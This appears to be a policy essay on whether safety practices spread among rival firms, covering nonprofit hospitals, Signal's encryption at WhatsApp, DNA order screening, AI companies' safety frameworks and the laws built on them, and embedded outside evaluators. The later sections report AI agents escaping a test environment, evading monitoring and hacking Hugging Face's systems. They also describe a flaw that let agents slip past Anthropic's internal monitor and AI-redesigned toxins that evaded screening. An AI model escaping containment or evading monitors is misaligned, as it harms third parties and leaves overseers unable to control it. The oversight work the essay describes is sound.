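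*What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) summarises Hirth's theory, which predicts that quality differences can disappear when non-profits hold a high enough share of a local market. The theory therefore gives a lone newcomer little reason for optimism. The Incidental Economist's *For-profit vs. non-profit* describes a 2007 study by Santerre and Vernon, which concluded that additional non-profit nursing homes would benefit consumers, with diminishing returns, while for-profit homes helped keep prices down, so more non-profits are not always better.

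For-profit competitors can also change how non-profits behave. Horwitz and Nichols studied American hospitals outside rural areas and found that non-profits with many for-profit rivals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. The services for-profit hospitals offered did not vary systematically with the number of non-profits they competed with. Non-profits still have to cover their costs. If for-profit neighbours attract the lucrative patients, a non-profit that used to break even starts losing money and has to close some unprofitable services or add profitable ones. It can therefore come to resemble its rivals even if its managers' goals stay the same.

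Medicare billing by American nursing facilities shows a similar pattern. Facilities receive more for patients they classify as needing the most care. *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski, 2016) found that non-profits put fewer patients in the highest-paying categories than for-profits did, but that both used those categories more in markets where for-profits dominated. Both studies observe associations, and for-profits may choose markets where lucrative business is plentiful. Still, the findings give reason to worry that a careful company will drift toward its competitors' practices if it funds its precautions from revenue it has to compete for.

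### A small organisation's code in a billion phones

The adoption of the Signal protocol by WhatsApp, which belonged to Facebook, is probably the best case of a tiny organisation changing the practice of a giant. Open Whisper Systems, which developed the protocol, had outside volunteers and a "small team of dedicated developers" (quoted in Snyder, 2014, *Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp gets a security boost*). The protocol provides end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and the company carrying it can't. It also keeps changing the keys, so someone who steals one can't unlock old conversations.

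WhatsApp and Open Whisper Systems announced their partnership in November 2014. On 5 April 2016 Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Open Whisper Systems, announced that the work was finished, writing as moxie0 in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (2016). By then the encryption covered chats, group chats, attachments and calls on every kind of phone that WhatsApp supported, including old Nokias and BlackBerrys. Fortune's *How WhatsApp is pushing to protect its users' privacy* (2016) put the number of users at one billion. They got the encryption by default and didn't have to understand it.

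Open Whisper Systems influenced WhatsApp by supplying a component that its much larger competitor could use. WhatsApp was not responding to lost customers, since Open Whisper Systems' own app, later called Signal, was far too small to threaten it. Adopting the component cost WhatsApp little, because the code was free and open source, as the Open Technology Fund notes, and the people who had written it helped to install it. (The fund, which the US government finances, had given Open Whisper Systems nearly $3 million.) WhatsApp also carried no advertising, so it gave up little revenue by losing the ability to read messages.

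The code then spread within Facebook. Muffett, an engineer who worked on encryption for Facebook Messenger, recalls that a senior executive wanted the team to write its own cryptography because he thought it would be faster. Muffett refused because home-made cryptography is notorious for hidden mistakes, and the team used the same library as WhatsApp. Google's Allo and the messaging app Wire also adopted the protocol. *Standardising by running code* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2019) studies how it became a de facto standard, and the book *Concealing for Freedom* describes the process as quasi-standardisation, in which something works and others redeploy it. Companies could adopt the protocol without a committee's approval or an agreement that competitors would adopt it at the same time.

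The case is strong on the first two checks for influence. WhatsApp acted after Open Whisper Systems had developed the protocol, and the copying was very specific because WhatsApp used the actual code.

It is less clear whether encryption harmed WhatsApp. It took little engineering work and had little effect on revenue, but it strained relations with governments. Brazilian judges ordered the service blocked in December 2015 and again in 2016 after it failed to hand over data for criminal investigations, and in March 2016 police arrested a Facebook vice-president over one such case. WhatsApp still completed the encryption the following month. A company with a billion users could withstand this pressure more easily than a start-up could.

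The Snowden disclosures of 2013 are the obvious alternative cause, but they do not explain the protocol itself. Ermoshina and Musiani say that large-scale encryption became a matter of public concern after the disclosures. According to Snyder, though, the protocol's developers had been working on it for about three years by November 2014, so they started before the disclosures. Apple had also encrypted iMessage end to end in 2011.

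They also don't explain why companies responded so differently to the same news. Messenger belonged to the same parent company and used the same code, but it offered encryption only as an option in 2016 and didn't make it the default until December 2023. Many of Messenger's features depended on the company's servers being able to read messages, so engineers had to rebuild those features. Telegram kept its own cryptography and still doesn't encrypt ordinary chats end to end.

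WhatsApp's founders also help explain why it adopted the Signal protocol, because they already wanted what Open Whisper Systems was offering. Jan Koum, who grew up in Soviet Ukraine, said that private communication mattered a great deal to him. Tom's Hardware's *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption* suggested that this was probably why WhatsApp could adopt the protocol under an owner less interested in privacy. Koum's co-founder, Brian Acton, later gave $50 million to start the Signal Foundation.

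So WhatsApp would probably have encrypted its messages in some form without Open Whisper Systems. With the small organisation's help, the encryption came sooner and was better, and Muffett and others had something ready-made to insist on. That is a large contribution, but a smaller one than persuading an unwilling competitor to change.

WhatsApp also copied only part of what made Signal private. Signal stores almost no data about its users and keeps no record of whom they talk to. WhatsApp did not adopt this practice, which would have hurt Facebook, its owner, in its main business of advertising. In August 2016, four months after completing its encryption, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some other account data with Facebook to improve advertising.

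A dominant company that has adopted a practice can require others to adopt it too. European Union law now requires WhatsApp to connect with outside messaging services that request it. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WhatsApp now supports messages with third parties*, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, prefers those services to use the Signal protocol and otherwise requires them to demonstrate equivalent security. A smaller service that wants to reach WhatsApp's users therefore has a strong commercial reason to meet a standard that began with a few volunteers and programmers.

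### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence online and receives the DNA by post, usually for ordinary research. But somebody could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist showed how few obstacles there were by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address.

In 2009 five of the largest gene synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agree to compare each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens, check who the customer is, have an expert review suspicious matches, and refuse the order if the results of these checks are unsatisfactory. They also keep records for years so that investigators can trace orders.

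Screening costs money and loses sales. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes half an hour to examine a flagged order for 1,000 bases of DNA. That $30 review uses up 7.5% of the order's $400 price at 40 cents a base, but more than a third of its $80 price at 8 cents a base. Synthesis prices have fallen several-fold since 2009, so the cost of screening has risen relative to the price of an order. A supplier that doesn't screen saves this money and delivers sooner, and its honest customers are unlikely to notice any difference in the DNA.

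The consortium grew to more than two dozen members, although on this reasoning it should have collapsed. It has long said its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This industry figure is hard to check because nobody keeps a full list of suppliers. Some non-members also screen, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones or how well.

The consortium's origins may explain why the large companies took part. A small group of mostly German firms had been drafting a code that required expert review of suspicious orders. In the summer of 2009, two larger companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a fixed list. Critics objected that this would lower the standard for everybody. The stricter standard apparently prevailed, since by November both companies had joined the IGSC, whose protocol included human review.

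Here the rivals acted later, copied a specific and expensive feature, and accepted a continuing cost, so the case passes the first three checks. It does much worse on the fourth, because several other pressures were pushing these companies to screen. The US government had been preparing guidance on screening since the smallpox story and published a draft in the same month. Large pharmaceutical customers preferred suppliers with a respectable policy. Any company whose DNA was used in an attack would have faced ruin, probably along with the rest of the industry. The German firms' draft may well have determined how the companies screened, however.

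Those pressures are weaker for a small supplier that has no pharmaceutical customers and operates in a country with no guidance, which is roughly where coverage ends. Coverage also has technical gaps. Laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that print short pieces of DNA in-house, so a supplier may never see the order. Short fragments are also harder to identify and can be joined later.

Even companies that screen can miss a determined buyer. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Esvelt helped to found a rival screening system, so he had an interest in showing that current methods fail, but the suppliers did ship the fragments. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them.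 After software makers issued a fix, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Such a fix helps every company that uses the software, but not companies that don't screen.

Government support came slowly. The US health department's final guidance, issued in October 2010, was voluntary and recommended checking stretches of 200 base pairs. The White House did not publish a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen until April 2024. Under that framework, the length checked was due to shrink to 50 bases by October 2026. Britain issued voluntary guidance later in 2024. A US executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the American framework, and they missed the deadline.

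The 2024 framework would have taken a large group of customers away from any supplier that refused to screen, without banning unscreened DNA. Skipping screening would have become a commercial disadvantage instead of an advantage. The IGSC had spent fifteen years showing that companies could screen and stay in business, which made such a rule much easier to propose, but its example alone had not persuaded the remaining suppliers to screen.

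### Which practices spread

The Signal and DNA cases contain several practices that met with different fates, sometimes inside the same company.

| Practice | Free to copy? | Visible to users? | Cheap to run? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's encryption at WhatsApp | Yes | Yes, through a notice in the chat | Yes | Default for all users 17 months after the announcement |
| Signal's encryption at Messenger | Yes | Yes | No, many features had to change | Optional in 2016, default in December 2023 |
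| Signal's minimal record-keeping | Yes | Barely | No, for a company that lives on advertising | WhatsApp did not copy it |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly, with free software now available | No | No, experts must review flagged orders | Most large suppliers adopted it and many others did not |

Being free to copy seems to matter least on its own, since every practice related to Signal was free and only some spread quickly. Running costs track the speed of adoption more closely. WhatsApp and Messenger had the same owner, used the same code and faced the same public concern about surveillance, but Messenger had to rebuild its product and took seven years longer to make encryption the default. These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a developer who wants others to adopt a safety practice should try to make it cheaper to run as well as publish it.

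Free screening software shows the limits of that strategy. SecureDNA, which Esvelt helped to found, and the Common Mechanism, from the non-profit IBBIS, remove much of the cost of starting to screen. But companies still have to pay experts to examine flagged orders, and they still lose the revenue from sales they refuse.

Whether customers prefer a safety practice they can see depends partly on whom it protects. A WhatsApp user who reads that a chat is encrypted learns that the practice benefits her. If a biologist reads that a supplier screens its orders, she learns that hers may take longer, to protect strangers who might otherwise die in an epidemic. Telling customers more about screening would therefore not necessarily make them prefer it.

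Costly AI practices such as delayed releases and internal monitoring are closer to DNA screening in this respect. Some AI safety techniques are more like the Signal protocol, particularly those that come as working code and make the product more reliable. A competitor might adopt one of these techniques within months, but that would be poor evidence that it would soon copy the costly practices too.

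## How safety frameworks spread from one company to the industry and into law

Anyone can read and copy a safety framework, and writing one takes few resources. If the pattern in the Signal and DNA cases holds, frameworks should have spread faster than most other safety practices. Anthropic often cites its own framework as evidence that the race to the top works, so the spread of frameworks is a favourable test for Amodei's theory.

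### Who published, and when

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Nearest AI summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Bletchley, November 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul, four days later |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | About 10 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | About 10 | Seoul, May 2024 |
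| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | About 17 | Paris, February 2025 |

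In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the companies with frameworks had announced them in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed the 12 companies with frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index in December 2025.

The median follower took 17 months to adopt a framework, which is a long time in this industry. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, then its largest model, in July 2024, seven months before it had a framework. Competition can push every company to be safer while some still act unsafely for a year and a half.

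Anthropic also kept changing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which other companies were supposed to match. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. The February 2026 version removed what many readers had taken as a promise to pause development even if competitors did not.

### Anthropic's example or the governments' deadline?

Imitation alone would not explain when companies published their frameworks. Two followed Anthropic in the first eight months, two more in the middle of 2024, and none that autumn, and then seven published at about the same time.

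In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February.

Two comparisons favour the deadline over Anthropic's example as the reason companies published safety frameworks. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had little reason to fear losing staff or customers to Anthropic, but it had signed the commitments in Seoul and published its framework in the same month as Meta. DeepSeek and Alibaba make models that compete with Anthropic's, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that neither had signed the commitments or published a framework.

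Some signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. METR names six signatories without a framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

An earlier, vaguer request had achieved less. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up their models responsibly. Meta and Amazon answered, but neither published a framework with capability thresholds until February 2025. Companies evidently responded better when they had a fixed date and were told what the document had to contain.

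The case for Anthropic's influence therefore rests mainly on the early followers. OpenAI had no deadline to meet when it published its framework in December 2023. But it had announced in late October, only five weeks after Anthropic's first RSP, that it was writing one, so it may have started before the RSP came out.

The idea originated outside Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates it to METR's own work in 2023, when the organization was called ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has described helping METR develop the idea and pitch it. ARC Evals had already tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies may have been responding to the same pitch, with Anthropic acting on it first.

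Small details give better evidence of copying. In its first RSP, Anthropic committed to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, then chose to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Google DeepMind could have arrived at its schedule independently, but Naver very probably took its numbers from Google DeepMind. If both companies copied, Anthropic influenced a rival, which then influenced a company that Anthropic hardly competes with.

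Anthropic also gave governments a working example. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risk below them. METR had proposed that structure, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Officials would have found it harder to ask 16 companies for a safety framework if no company had written one, although by May 2024 they could also have pointed to OpenAI's.

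Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and several copied specific features of its framework. But the Paris deadline explains the timing of the last seven much better than Anthropic's example does. Without the deadline, some of them would probably have taken even longer.

### What the followers wrote

METR compared the contents of the 12 frameworks in December 2025. All of them describe safeguards against misuse, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Each count includes every framework that mentions the element, however vaguely.

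Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure the quality of each framework by scoring it from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

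Anthropic's safety framework scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI's scored 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a company with the median score could have tripled it by copying provisions that were already public.

The two earliest adopters are well ahead, but after them a later date didn't mean a weaker document. The three companies that first published in the middle of 2024 average 14%, and the seven from early 2025 average 17%. (Stelling and colleagues scored the latest versions available during their study, which for Anthropic was the one from May 2025.)

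These scores have several weaknesses. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal and describe an ideal that no AI company was trying to meet. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which finished third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it judged more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly.

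The detailed scores show that most of the companies that followed left out the more demanding provisions. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models. Eight companies scored zero for having such an officer. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they test. No company, including Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

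G42 is an exception. It promised annual outside audits of its compliance and scored higher than Anthropic on that measure. It also matched Anthropic's score for letting staff report problems safely. A follower can therefore copy demanding provisions and improve on them, at least when a non-profit helps with the drafting.

A promise to stop would be the most expensive part of a framework to keep, and no company scored above 50% for its promise. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down. Meta's promise applied only when its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which leaves out dangers that a rival's model already poses. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them, and OpenAI had a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry.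 One careless release could loosen the obligations of several careful companies at once.

xAI's standards fell even before its framework was final. The February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version did not. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It also released the model without a document reporting its evaluation results, although it had promised to share them.

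There is better evidence that frameworks changed conduct at the three leading companies. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models under stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that they did so because internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards, which included tighter security and real-time monitoring, cost money and annoy customers whose harmless questions get blocked. Anthropic acted in May with Claude Opus 4, and the other two followed by August.

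Although three months is a much shorter gap than 17, the three companies may have acted in parallel that summer rather than imitating Anthropic. Their models were reaching similar capabilities at about the same time, and each company already had a policy that called for extra protection. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

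### From company policy to law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

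Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up with similar duties and the same test for which companies it covers. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

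Karnofsky argues that, in the current political climate, lawmakers can much more easily require what developers already do than something no developer does. He helped design safety frameworks partly as a testing ground for regulation, so he has a stake in the claim. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps test the claim by comparing six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. The most ambitious bills failed, and the modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

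The claim holds less well for individual practices.

| Practice | In the 12 company frameworks | In the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and publishing a framework | All 12 | Required in California, New York and Illinois, and part of the EU Code |
| Not releasing a model whose risk is too high | Nine, often hedged | Absent from SB 53 and removed from RAISE; under the EU Code the company judges whether the risk is acceptable |
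| Review by outside auditors or evaluators | Substantial at G42 and Anthropic, partial at OpenAI | Removed from SB 53 and RAISE, required in Illinois, required with exceptions by the EU Code |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Strongest at Anthropic and G42 | In SB 53, the Illinois law and the EU Code, but removed from RAISE |

The publication of safety frameworks fits the claim that lawmakers require what companies already do. Halting a release seems to contradict it, because nine companies had written down conditions for halting and New York's legislators still removed the requirement. But Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would stop for long on its own. In his view, the companies had written about halting but had no practice of it for lawmakers to require.

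Whistleblower protection is an exception in the other direction, because most laws include it although few companies had made strong promises about it. Illinois's SB 315 is a more serious exception because it requires outside evaluation, which is expensive and which most company frameworks included little of.

Company opposition explains the table about as well as existing practice does, and CSIS attributes several of the deletions to that opposition. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies seldom fight rules they already follow. Whistleblower protection places little burden on companies and met little resistance, which slightly favours the opposition explanation.

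It is also unclear how much of this legislation originated with Anthropic. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. According to CSIS, the same people and companies shaped every text. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The computing threshold in the state laws comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a transparency law was the only one of the nine texts that did not cover security measures.

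Legal deadlines then had much the same effect as the Paris summit. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. The financial incentive is weak, since Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but legal departments also want to avoid a violation on record. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Calvin, who works at the advocacy group Encode, complained that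 Anthropic was the first company to do this and that the new document contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defends the change, as he did the rewritten RSP, by saying the company needs flexibility. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI split its policies in the same way in May 2026. It may have copied the practice from Anthropic, and the practice makes commitments easier to revise.

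### Who gains when a practice becomes law

A company that already pays for a precaution has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. In the earlier example of a costly practice that buyers cannot see, a law requiring both companies to follow the practice would raise Alder's profit from 4 to 5.44. Alder would gain from the law whether or not it cares about safety, so its support for the law is little evidence of its motives.

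Laws that require safety frameworks may hurt small developers most. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% at one with $50 million. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of harming start-ups and of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit.

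SB 53 fits that accusation poorly. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so start-ups are exempt from them. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. On those estimates, the law would bind two of Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic, which would support Sacks's accusation. But Anthropic has published a compliance framework, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it. The exemption also helps some serious competitors, such as DeepSeek, whose models fell below the computing threshold according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

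Among rival developers, Meta lobbied for a federal law that would override state rules, while xAI took no public position on SB 53 or RAISE, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time the company's critics were safety advocates who thought the rules were too weak. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft required outside evaluators to assess each company but let the evaluators certify themselves, so companies could shop for the least demanding one. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

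Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The court would also have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

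Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed, although he credited the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Four months earlier, the government had used export controls to cut off foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Hashim suggested that this had motivated the company, which had reason to fear officials who could act without a court. The draft's rules would have protected every frontier developer, so it is a better example of a leader helping to write rules the whole industry could accept than of one burdening its rivals.

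*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company soon promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft was based on ideas Anthropic had already published in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and left out some of what the company wanted. He argued that Congress should override state laws only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. He also said the power to block a model could be abused, so courts should apply a real test, but not one so strict that the government could never use the power.

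In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this procedure inadequate. Cimino had compared it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Cimino's defence of the blocking standard also shows a risk in turning existing practice into law. Anthropic had taken the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, where they defined the catastrophes that companies must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they became the level of danger the government would have to prove before it could stop a model. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. Hashim noted that the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for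 evaluators or safe models, so once the draft displaced the state laws, only Congress could have raised the minimum.

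## The spread of outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators were central to Anthropic's draft bill. Without waiting for a law, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to its internal systems in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI did the same a month later. The pledges, the dates and many of the terms are public, which makes this the best-documented recent case of an AI company adopting a rival's safety practice.

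### How outsiders tested models before

Evaluators usually tested a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) over the internet, shortly before the model's release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that such tests reveal little about the company's own practices, such as how it monitors the AI agents working on its projects. Companies also decided when to invite outsiders. In their frameworks, OpenAI promised outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised it "as appropriate".

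OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms for evaluators in that period. They signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, although some declined. Its sample contract made its own terms confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to tell readers how restricted its work had been. Some evaluators got deeper access, for example to a model's written reasoning or to versions without the usual safeguards. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

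Evaluators had long argued that this was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine just by questioning a model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

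In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests, while o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better.

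This exercise showed that two rivals could examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. It is weak evidence that either influenced the other, because they agreed to a swap and neither had to act alone. A competitor is also an odd choice of inspector, because it gains from finding faults but has a reason to be gentle if the other company is about to publish a report on its models. Each company examined only the other's models, not its internal controls.

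### From a pilot to two pledges

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In this pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice the flaw.

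OpenAI let outside evaluators in weeks before Amodei pledged anything, though it did so after an emergency. During internal testing in July, its agents broke out of their closed test environment, evaded monitoring and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

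Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September, researchers had also found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. In the same week, a researcher who had worked at both companies resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both of gambling with people's lives.

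In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The pledge was the first step in his plan to slow AI development, and he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. He also named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two main reasons for concern, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

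Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day. Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expressed general support. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the work, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. The assessors would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had met the conditions the argument depended on. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

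### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed developers of frontier models should have:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems;
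2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is two pages long and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could help one company's practices spread directly to the others.

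The auditor clause is much weaker than Amodei's pledge. An auditor could spend two weeks a year reading documents the company had selected and still satisfy the clause as Mascellino describes it. A company could therefore sign the accord without agreeing to the demanding part of Amodei's proposal. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", which is fair as a description of its general direction.

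Google, Meta and xAI all signed the accord, and Musk had already endorsed the general idea of embedded evaluators. Neither the accord nor his endorsement requires a company to give evaluators access to its internal systems, and it is unclear whether any of the three had done so by early December. The case for Anthropic's influence therefore depends on what OpenAI did.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

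Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

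A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

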